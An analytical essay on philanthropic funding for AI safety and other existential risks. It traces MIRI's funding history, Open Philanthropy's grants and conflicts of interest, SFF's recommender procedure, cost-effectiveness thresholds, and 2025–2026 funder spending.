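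MIRI is a good test case because outsiders have been assessing it since 2010 and it has changed direction several times. Its founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and that the charity turned to making such AI safe around 2003. People who donated in 2001 were therefore funding an attempt to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, which MIRI now wants to stop.

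### Putting people off the cause

In 2010 Sinick believed that giving to SIAI made extinction more likely. He argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* that people who find one of a speaker's claims incredible tend to turn against everything else the speaker supports. His example was Yudkowsky, who was asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky named one colleague who would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" and another who would look out for a new Yudkowsky. Most of the clever people Sinick had met in graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe him, and Sinick thought this had made them less willing to think about existential risk at all.

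Carl Shulman agreed that SIAI had done some harm of this kind but thought its overall effect on the cause was good. Both he and Sinick were relying on impressions. Sinick advised donors to tell SIAI that they would give if, and only if, it made its staff more careful about what they said. That is a sensible offer from a donor who doesn't know whether a charity is helping or hurting, but a charity has little reason to listen to one small donor.

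Open Philanthropy reached a similar view six years later, after talking to MIRI at length. It believed that how MIRI communicated had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also credited MIRI as one of the first to describe in detail the problem of giving an AI the right values. MIRI's writings attracted some researchers and repelled others, but no one counted how many.

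### Karnofsky's review

By 2012 SIAI was calling itself the Singularity Institute, or SI. Karnofsky had three main objections to its plan:

- An AI designed to pursue a "friendly" goal would still be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
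- SI overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent would go on to act on its own answer. Karnofsky thought that tools were much safer and that most software naturally took this form.
- SI's picture of the future was too specific. He thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

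Luke Muehlhauser, SI's executive director, answered that SI had always considered friendly AI very hard, so the first objection mattered only if tools were a safer alternative, which he doubted. He argued that tools could also cause havoc, and that people could gain money and power by turning them into agents. Even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could still build an agent. On the third objection, he said SI wanted to train experts who could recognise which research would stay relevant, rather than bet on one theory.

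Muehlhauser was right about the incentives, since companies now sell AI agents. Karnofsky's third objection has also held up well, because AI companies train their systems on data and don't write down the kind of goal that SI's theory was about. A donor in 2012 who wanted to know whether SI's research would help had to predict both developments.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation. SI had few impressive endorsements and no clear targets that outsiders could hold it to. Its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational but had achieved little to show it, and they spent most of their time on things other than AI theory. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the charity, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that withholding money would probably help SI's mission more than giving it. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to save their money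 in a fund for that purpose until they found a better option.

Muehlhauser accepted much of this. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* he recalled that when he phoned SI's advisers after taking over, most of them said nobody at SI had ever asked for their advice. By 2012 the charity had a strategic plan, and three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts. Yudkowsky added that he had never been able to run the organisation himself, and that donations had kept it going long enough to find someone who could. This only partly justifies patience with a young charity, because another commenter pointed out that several of the reforms had cost very little.

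The theft also shows that donors who punish charities for the faults they hear about will end up favouring charities that hide their faults. According to a comment on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), SI's board expected to suffer for reporting the theft but reported it anyway. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and not disclosed it.

Elsewhere in that discussion, a reader said the claim that SI was exceptionally good at turning money into lower existential risk was extraordinary, and asked for extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky replied that large consequences don't make a claim improbable. He was right, but the reader was doubting that SI was exceptional. Most organisations aren't, and SI's record up to then gave no reason to assume that it was.

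### Four grants from Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.6 million in general support between 2016 and 2020.

| Year | Amount | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Doubt about its own negative assessment, and MIRI's early work on the problem |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive review by one outstanding researcher |
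| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | The combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | The combined judgements of a committee |

The 2016 grant followed an unusually thorough assessment. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and sent most of them to four technical advisers and eight academics. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. With one notable exception, the reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. Together, the results were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. It now looks as if MIRI should have been preparing for that scenario.

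Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving $1.5 million a year. It still gave $500,000, partly because so few people were qualified to judge the work and partly because MIRI thought about the danger so differently from everyone else.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their reaction was hardly evidence about the quality of its work. But a donor can't count this in MIRI's favour, because the same argument would apply to poor research.

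A leading machine learning researcher then reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and was very enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives this review as a main reason for the larger grant, although most of its advisers' arguments still left the organisation sceptical. One enthusiastic review could arise by chance, however. If each of 13 reviewers has a 10% chance of loving mediocre work, the chance that at least one will love it is about 75%. Open Philanthropy argues that it wanted only a reasonable chance of something extremely valuable, and that this reviewer was better qualified than most.

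A committee set the size of the next two grants by combining its members' judgements. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it repeated this in 2020. The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received. About eight months after MIRI announced it, Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

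This doesn't prove the grants were a mistake. A bet with a 10% chance of great success will probably fail, and a single failure looks the same whether the chance was 10% or zero. A funder that made 50 such bets and recorded the odds each time could check whether about five succeeded, but someone who gives to only one organisation can't.

### From research to advocacy

MIRI began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and turned to public advocacy and policy in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would learn to control smarter-than-human AI in time, and a little more hopeful that governments might agree to halt its development for a very long time, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

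In a footnote to Bourgon's update, a colleague named Lisa disagreed, arguing that MIRI's longer-term advantage lay in research, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. A donor who chose MIRI for its mathematics had another reason to be unhappy, because general support funds whatever the leaders decide to do next.

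The new work is much more visible. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, and Bourgon testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee. In 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and published memos on subjects such as China's willingness to cooperate.

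It is unclear whether any of this lowered the risk. Several members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) on the EA Forum, one reader asked which projects had succeeded and how anyone could tell. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, named the early theoretical research and the book as successes. He called the abandoned research push the right bet, though it had led to essentially nothing.

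Sabien also thought MIRI's staff were usually about right when they estimated a project's chance of working. Donors could check this if MIRI published those forecasts before each project began. He acknowledged that MIRI wants the freedom to try odd things without fully justifying each one, and that donors who want to buy a specific product should give MIRI less money.

### Reasons to pay for outside work

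The best reason to fund any of these organisations is that AI companies have a financial interest in what safety research finds. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a fundraising appeal by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, argues that companies may play down dangers or prefer solutions that protect their own position. Researchers outside the companies can disagree with them more freely. The Fund had a financial interest too, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the Fund.

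The AI Futures Project's November forecast used an estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from METR, a non-profit that depends on donations. The estimate is more credible because Anthropic didn't pay for it. The forecasters then changed their published dates, so at least one piece of donor-funded work in 2026 changed what other people believed.

The Fund's second argument is that companies concentrate on studying their own large models and testing them for dangerous abilities, and neglect some other kinds of research. Smaller groups are better placed to work on theory, on the inner workings of small models, and on systems that resist deliberate attempts to fool them. The argument is weakened by the possibility that companies neglect some of this work for good reason. Theory did badly in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, although the survey's questions favoured quick results.

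Some neglected subjects are not technical. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million to study, among other things, how to prevent coups that use AI. No AI company has an obvious reason to pay outsiders to study how its own leaders might seize power. Forethought also told donors that it had a strong pool of applicants but expected to hire fewer of them than it thought best, so extra money would pay for more hires. The *Center on Long-Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked for $400,000 to expand research on topics such as the personas that AI systems adopt. Donors can learn far more about the marginal return from requests like these than from an organisation's reputation.

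Outside groups have influenced state law as well. The advocacy group Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It also co-sponsored SB 53, a narrower bill that became law in 2025 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills and might have found other supporters, so donors can't take full credit for SB 53.

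Donors can also fund training. AI companies hire established researchers but do less to teach newcomers. Suppose a programme trains 100 people at $40,000 each, and 20 of them become safety researchers, half of whom would have done so anyway. The donor pays $400,000 for each additional researcher. If five other trainees use what they learned to build more powerful AI, the programme may still be worthwhile, but counting only the 20 successes would make it look far better than it is.

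### Research that makes AI more useful

Some critics fear that safety research hastens danger. An AI that does what its users want is safer in one sense, but it is also a better product, so companies may release systems they would otherwise have held back.

Suppose a company has a 40% chance of releasing a new system, which would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 4%. Safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe after release to 8%, but it also reassures the company, and the chance of release rises to 60%. The overall risk is then 4.8%, so the research has done harm. It would have helped if the chance of release had stayed below 50%.

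The best reply is that competition already pushes companies to release their systems. If the system in the example was going to be released anyway, the same research lowers the risk from 10% to 8%. Donors can also choose work that is less likely to give false reassurance, such as tests for dangerous abilities, which give a company a reason to wait if they find one. A method that stops small failures may hide a large one. The worry is most serious if AI seems safe until it suddenly proves dangerous, because fixing the small failures then removes the only warnings.

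Safety organisations have also helped AI companies more directly. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's largest donor. Thiel became the company's first investor. The founders might well have found the money elsewhere, and DeepMind has since done much safety research. Still, the introduction may have affected the world more than anything MIRI published in those years, and no one can confidently say whether the effect was good.

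### Funders with ties to AI companies

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, about twice as much as MIRI received in its four grants, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI already had much larger pledges from others, so Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would let it influence how OpenAI handled safety. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its own technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister.

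These two men had also been among the advisers who reviewed MIRI's research in 2016. A third adviser, Chris Olah, later helped Amodei found Anthropic. Amodei also helped to review applications for another round of safety funding, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*. The same problem arises with Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports MIRI. He was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

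Even in good faith, people who build AI in one way will naturally find research that fits their approach more convincing, and MIRI's research did not fit. In Open Philanthropy's defence, hardly anyone else in 2016 knew enough to judge the work. Open Philanthropy published many of the reviews, brought in outside academics, and chose papers partly to avoid any that Christiano might have worked on. Christiano also tended to be the adviser most favourable to MIRI.

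It is doubtful that the OpenAI grant bought much influence. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days. A seat on that board evidently gave less influence than it had seemed to. Donors without ties to AI companies can do the most good here by funding work that might embarrass those companies.

### Money that would have come anyway

A donation achieves little if someone else would have funded the same work. Companies have good reason to fund research that makes their current products work as intended, because they keep most of the benefit. They have much less reason to fund theory that any rival could use for free, so a donation to that research is more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen. Governments may eventually pay for some of it, but a donor who expects dangerous AI in a year or two can't rely on that.

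A donation's effect depends just as much on what other donors do. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It was open to giving more if others gave enough to keep its share from rising above half, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). Under that rule, a dollar from another donor could bring in a second dollar from Open Philanthropy instead of replacing one. MIRI (2020) put the share at roughly 60% for the next two years, or almost exactly half without the part that came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur.

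Matching offers can mislead donors about how much their gifts add. At the end of 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million that MIRI raised. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, so MIRI received the whole match and ended up with about $3.4 million, well short of its $6 million target. Donations passed the limit by about $200,000, so if any one donor who gave less than that had given nothing, MIRI would still have received the whole match. Each dollar from such a donor therefore added only one dollar to MIRI's total, not two.

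MIRI also expected to have $10 million in reserve before counting any of these gifts, and its median budget for 2026 was $8 million. An additional dollar mostly bought financial security and the confidence to hire, which is worth something, but less than a dollar that keeps a good researcher from leaving.

### Evidence of results

Campos and Schiff point out that some of the dangers these organisations work on may appear only in the future, which limits what anyone can learn now about which strategies work. The best answer is for donors to look for earlier signs of success, such as whether independent experts respect the research, whether a company changed how it tests or releases a system because of it, and whether lawmakers used a proposal. Books, papers, laws and forecasts are fairly easy to find, but evidence that a company or government would have behaved differently without the work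 is much rarer. *The case for independent AI safety funding* mentions methods from small groups that AI companies later adopted, but doesn't name them.

Without such evidence, comparisons between these organisations depend heavily on guesses. One method treats the problem of controlling advanced AI as a project with an unknown price, so that extra money helps only if it takes total spending past that price. Suppose a donor's best guess is that the price is $100 billion and that the world will spend $1 billion. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of two, another $100 million raises the chance of success by less than one in a million. If each is typically wrong by a factor of ten, the same money raises it by about 0.4 percentage points, more than 5,000 times as much. (Both figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

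In one comparison of this kind, policy work came out about three times as cost-effective as technical research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, it was over 1,000 times as cost-effective, but technical research was more cost-effective if the problem had close to an even chance of being solved without government action. The method can help show a donor which belief matters most, but not whether a particular policy group is any good.

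A donor can at least work out how much an organisation would have to achieve. Counting only people alive today, MIRI's $8 million budget for 2026 would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 3.5 million to match the best health charities. Matching Matheny's asteroid programme would take a reduction of only one in 5 billion. If a lasting international halt to superintelligence would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, MIRI would match the health charities by raising the probability of such a halt by 6 in a million.

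That sounds easy, but it assumes the work helps. Suppose there is a 45% chance that MIRI's campaign makes a halt less likely, by as much as it would otherwise make one more likely, perhaps because it puts off the people it needs to persuade. The expected benefit then falls by nine-tenths, and the campaign would need an effect ten times as large to be worth the same money. Sinick raised this problem in 2010. Donors could now address it by paying someone independent to ask lawmakers and AI researchers, before and after a campaign, what they think of the danger and why.

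## How large funders divide a budget under uncertainty

A small donor can pick one good organisation, but a foundation with $1 billion to give away has to fund dozens. To divide the money perfectly, it would need to know how quickly the return on each option falls as spending rises. Nobody knows that for AI safety, so large funders rely on what they can obtain, such as a rough score for each cause, a price limit, or the opinions of people they trust.

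### Scoring whole causes

Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours have both compared causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Defined as follows, the three multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar:

- Importance: the good that solving the whole problem would do.
- Tractability: the share of the problem that 1% more spending would solve.
- Neglectedness: the percentage by which an extra dollar raises spending.

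A reader of Sinick's *Other Existential Risks* proposed nearly the same formula in 2010. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, the world spends $2 billion a year on reducing it, and 1% more money would remove 1/100,000 of that risk. Then $20 million lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Suppose asteroids carry a one-in-a-million risk, the world spends $300 million a year on them, and 1% more would remove 1/1,000 of that risk. Then $3 million lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. On these figures, a dollar spent on AI safety reduces extinction risk 150 times as much as a dollar spent on asteroids.

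Asteroid work is far more tractable in this example and somewhat more neglected, but AI's importance outweighs both. Asteroid work would rank first only if spending 1% more on AI risk removed less than one part in 15 million of that risk. Nobody can measure that fraction, so the formula mostly shows a funder how much the ranking depends on it.

Funders often assign points instead of estimating the quantities in the formula, which can mislead them. If each point stands for a factor of ten, a cause with six points is 1,000 times as good as one with three, though its score is only twice as high. The formula also ranks causes rather than individual grants. A foundation that ruled out asteroids in the 1990s because the cause scored badly would have missed the chance to fund the cheap early searches for the largest ones.

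### Paying for a few big successes

In 2016 Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's approach as "hits-based giving". Like an investor in new companies, the funder accepts that most grants will achieve little, because a few successes can outweigh all the failures. Suppose a safe $1 million grant does 2 units of good, while a risky one of the same size has a 5% chance of doing 100. A hundred risky grants do 500 units of good in expectation, against 200 for a hundred safe ones. If the risky grants succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.6% for a hundred grants and 60% for ten. If all hundred depend on one theory of AI that has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that they all fail is 95%.

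Unlike an investor, who eventually sees which companies succeeded, a funder trying to prevent extinction may never find out which of its grants worked, or whether any did. It therefore can't easily tell whether it is taking sensible risks or making excuses for weak projects.

The approach also affects how a foundation makes decisions, because committees tend to reject unusual ideas. At Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led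 by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Approving grants quickly helps if time is short, but it gives people fewer chances to notice that a grant could do harm.

### Separate budgets for separate outlooks

Open Philanthropy adopted worldview diversification, which means it divides its budget among several worldviews and looks for the best grants within each share. A worldview here is a set of debatable moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving. One might focus on the health of people alive today, another on animals, and a third on the long-term future.

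A simple expected-value calculation could instead give the whole budget to one outlook. If a dollar does 100 times as much good under the long-term outlook as under the others, even a 5% chance that this outlook is right makes spending on it worth five times as much. Worldview diversification avoids this by not putting all the outlooks on one scale. That is partly reasonable, because there is no agreed rate for trading a hen's freedom from a cage against a one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk. Funding several programmes also lets a foundation build expertise that it will need if it changes its mind.

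But the shares are somewhat arbitrary. A foundation that counts "the long-term future" as one outlook may give it a third of the money, while one that splits it in two may give it half. Fixed shares can also prevent useful trades. Suppose the staff working on AI think money is worth twice as much to them now as in five years, while the health staff think it is worth the same. If the health programme lent $100 million to the AI programme and got back $150 million in five years, both staffs would consider themselves better off.

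This method does little to help someone who wants to fund asteroid surveys. Work on asteroids and work on AI both fall under the long-term outlook, so they compete for the same share of the budget, and that share still goes to the work with the highest expected return.

### A price limit for risk reduction

Another method is to set a maximum price for a given cut in risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Nuño Sempere, 2026), written a few years before publication for the charity evaluator SoGive, reviews ten ways of judging grants. Randomised trials are impossible because they would require several copies of the world to compare. Sempere advised against checklists and thought expert intuition useful in moderation. He was also reluctant to copy another fund, partly because the one he had considered, the Long-Term Future Fund, spent only about an hour on each grant.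 He preferred to estimate intermediate results, such as research papers or contact with policymakers, and to check each grant against thresholds.

His unit is a one-in-10,000 cut in existential risk, and he proposed three prices for it:

- About $5.4 million. He divided the money available for reducing existential risk, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, by a total risk of 7% to 30%. A funder should eagerly take anything cheaper.
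- About $27 million, his median estimate for training and employing technical AI safety researchers. A grant that costs more is probably worse than simply paying for more of them.
- About $3 billion, based on a project employing 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to remove a risk that would otherwise be certain to kill everyone. A funder should reject anything more expensive.

The donor in earlier examples, who spends $100 million for a one-in-a-million cut in risk, is paying at a rate of $10 billion for this unit and would fail even the last test. At Sempere's median price for AI research, $100 million would buy a cut about 375 times as large. His estimate starts from a guess that the whole AI safety community has lowered the risk by between 0.01% and 2%. SoGive doubted several of the inputs and thought the community might have achieved more with fewer people.

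With a range that wide, the result depends heavily on how a funder takes the average. In his model, the average price of cutting risk by one unit is $94 billion, because in a few cases the researchers achieve almost nothing and the price becomes huge. But a funder who wants the largest expected cut in risk should average the cut per dollar, which comes to one unit for every $7.4 million.

Matheny's asteroid programme costs $4 trillion per unit, more than 1,000 times the upper limit. Sempere would take a price above that limit as a sign that the work could never be scaled up to deal with the danger, but this doesn't hold for asteroids, since $20 billion would halve the whole risk and the world could easily afford it. The price is still a good reason for a donor to prefer something cheaper. If a donor counts only people now alive, comparing the programme with the best health charities gives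 almost the same limit, $2.8 billion per unit.

Sempere thought many people confuse what something is worth with what they should pay for it. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy excellent ones for less than $500. Likewise, the enormous value of humanity's future doesn't justify an expensive AI grant if a cheaper one would lower the risk just as much.

### Taking turns with the money

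The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on grants, comes closest to asking directly for the missing curves. It recruits several recommenders, who state how much good each applicant would do with its first dollars and how the good done by each further dollar falls as the grant grows. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns giving a little money to whichever applicant they value most at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders discuss the results, revise their numbers and run it again. Tallinn makes similar judgements about how much money to entrust to each recommender.

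Suppose a funder gives $300,000 each to two recommenders, Ann and Ben, who are considering three applicants. The table shows how they value each successive $100,000.

| Applicant | Ann's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety laboratory | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Biosecurity group | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 6, 4, 3, 2 |
| Asteroid survey | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 1, 0 |

1. Ann gives $100,000 to the laboratory (10), and Ben gives $100,000 to the asteroid survey (9).
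2. Ann gives to the laboratory again (8). Ben values a second grant to the survey at only 5, so he chooses the biosecurity group (6).
3. Ann gives to the laboratory a third time (6). Ben values more biosecurity at 4, so he returns to the asteroid survey (5).

The laboratory gets $300,000, the survey $200,000 and the biosecurity group $100,000. If Tallinn had averaged the two sets of values and funded the highest averages, the survey and the biosecurity group would have swapped amounts, because taking turns favours applicants that one person rates very highly over those that everyone rates fairly well.

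Ann and Ben also don't need to measure good in the same units. If Ann multiplied all her numbers by ten, taking turns would give the same result, but averaging would now leave the asteroid survey with nothing. Like worldview diversification, taking turns protects a minority view from someone who claims much larger stakes.

However, the recommender who values a project most may have overestimated it, as with the optimiser's curse. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added an imaginary recommender that used the average of everyone's values, but it directed only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). MIRI received $1.561 million from three recommenders chosen for their interest in freedom, $46,000 from the six on the main panel and nothing from the imaginary one. Two of the main panel's members led MIRI,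 so the gap may partly reflect conflicts of interest.

Recommenders could also cheat. If Ben cared about the laboratory as much as Ann did, he could give it low values, let her pay for it and spend his own share on asteroids. Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a new platform, based on the same procedure, on which donors who want the same grant share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $2 million and wants to give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. This is fair if both are honest, but the second donor could save money by hiding their interest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender four times, admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people could game the system but thinks others would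 notice.

Time may be a bigger problem than cheating, because a precise curve based on a few minutes' reading is mostly a first impression. Mowshowitz reports that recommenders had more than 200 applications to consider in 2026 and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the work, or about nine minutes per application. He spent longer and still felt short of time.

### What funders spend

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

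The table compares it with other private funders. The figures for Coefficient Giving and SFF come from their own announcements, and SFF's cover all causes. The rest come from the *ai safety funder bulletin*, an online digest from mid-2026, and are partly guesses.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
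| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| SFF | 34 | 20–40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |

These funders expect to spend nearly $1.8 billion on AI in 2026, more than the $1.6 billion cost of NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope. When Sinick compared AI research with asteroid surveys in 2010, the AI side of the comparison was a small charity funded by donations. AI safety can now be called neglected only relative to the size of the danger or to what AI companies spend.

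Catastrophic risks other than AI get far less private money. Juan García (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, calculated that about $29 million of SFF's recommendations went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. No asteroid survey appears on SFF's published list, though perhaps none applied. The Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that a group of foundations working on nuclear weapons received nearly 500 applications and funded 12, for a total of $5.44 million. Coefficient Giving committed about 65 times that amount to AI in one month. The rejected nuclear projects may have been poor, but a donor looking for an overlooked bargain could reasonably start by reading their applications.

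### New money from AI companies

In July 2026 Mowshowitz expected a lot of new charitable money soon, including from people who could sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI went public. If these donors gave $18 billion to reduce existential risk, that would be roughly ten times this year's expected spending on AI safety, and more than Sempere's highest figure for all the money available. It would raise Sempere's lowest price limit from $5.4 million to about $16 million, because funders with more money have to accept less cost-effective work. Coefficient Giving also expects more donors, but says it is unclear how much money will arrive, or when.

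The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is already giving, but much of its money goes to other causes. The funder bulletin estimates that about a quarter of the $1 billion the foundation plans to give in 2026 will go to AI safety. In October the foundation announced $50 million for 163 American community organisations, including arts groups and local news outlets (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

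More money should lower the marginal return. Under the earlier formula for diminishing returns, with s set at $100 million, raising a field's funding from $500 million to $1.8 billion cuts the return on the next dollar by about two-thirds. So far, grant-makers report the opposite. Mowshowitz found much better options in 2026 than in earlier rounds and would have liked his choices to receive far more money. Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time. Both reports could be right if more good researchers are starting projects, or if AI progress has made the same work more urgent. But grant-makers tend to like the grants they have found, so an independent check of the weakest ones they approved would be better evidence of the marginal return than their own reports.

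Coefficient Giving's share of the table's total is falling from about 72% to 56%, so funding may be becoming less dependent on one organisation. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Benjamin Todd (2024) suggested that $1 billion held by a separate foundation might be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. He reasoned that if the community had $20 billion to allocate, new ideas that made its decisions 10% better would be worth $2 billion. A separate foundation could also fund good projects that Open Philanthropy had missed, and organisations would no longer depend on a single group of decision-makers.

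A commenter replied that the new foundation would have to find grants twice as good as Open Philanthropy's every year, while paying for its own staff. Open Philanthropy might also stop funding whatever the new foundation was likely to fund. Todd partly accepted this. His first argument seems the strongest, but it works only if the new foundation thinks differently, and adding donors does little for independence if they all consult the same people. For example, Lightcone Commons's first donors include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, and two of its evaluators, Mowshowitz and Nate Soares of MIRI, were SFF recommenders in 2025.

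Funding from donors whose wealth is in AI shares also depends on how well AI companies do. A law that stopped the development of more powerful AI would probably make these donors much poorer, so they may be reluctant to fund groups that campaign for one. If AI companies did badly, these donors would all lose money at once, and many safety organisations could lose their funding in the same year.

### Spending now or saving

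Coefficient Giving argues for spending faster because powerful AI may arrive within the next few years, and because new donors may soon have more money than existing organisations can use well. It considers money received today worth more than money arriving in two years, since organisations need time to hire and plan.

Suppose a foundation can spend $100 million now or invest it for two years at 7% and end up with $114 million. If there is a 30% chance that AI will have made the work useless by then, the expected useful amount is $80 million. Saving is then worthwhile only if the foundation learns enough in those two years to make its grants 1.25 times as good. If new donors have also halved the marginal return by then, its grants would have to be 2.5 times as good. A foundation that expects AI to take decades could ignore the 30% risk, and would need little or no improvement to justify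 waiting.

Spending quickly is also risky. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy. If the expected donors never appear, groups that have grown on such grants will have to shrink when the money runs out, unless Coefficient Giving keeps funding them.

Funders who save in AI shares would probably gain most if AI advanced quickly, which is when safety work would be most urgent, but the extra money might come too late to use. Donors funding asteroid detection face much less pressure to spend quickly. On Matheny's figures, the chance of an extinction-level impact is about one in 100 million a year, so waiting two years for a better telescope design adds very little risk.

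SFF's procedure can treat saving as another applicant. If Ben thought $100,000 kept for next year was worth 5.5 units, he would save his last $100,000 instead of giving the asteroid survey its second grant. An early round included such an option, called "hold".

### How closely funders follow the rule

Funders use cause scores and price limits to try to apply the highest-return rule with poor information. Hits-based giving also follows the rule, since it means choosing a higher expected value over a safer result. Worldview diversification and SFF's procedure follow it only in part. Each worldview's or recommender's share of the budget is aimed at the highest return, but nobody moves money between the shares to make their returns equal.

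Funders already act on part of the astronomy objection. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. At $1 billion a year in AI spending by Coefficient Giving over that time, the data would pay for themselves if they made its other grants about 2.3% more effective. One Coefficient Giving team plans for powerful AI within a few years, while others work on different timescales. The UK government's AISI runs a £27 million fund for alignment research, which is closer to an ordinary science programme. The fund received more than 800 applications and chose 60 grantees. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.

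But funders still decide who judges the applications, and none lets safety researchers agree on a common list of priorities as astronomers do. SFF deliberately avoids consensus. The information funders pay for is also mostly about AI, and few grants support the comparisons between risks that Sinick wanted in 2010. Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team, which studies how to compare causes, received $166,000 in SFF's 2025 round, about 0.5% of the total.
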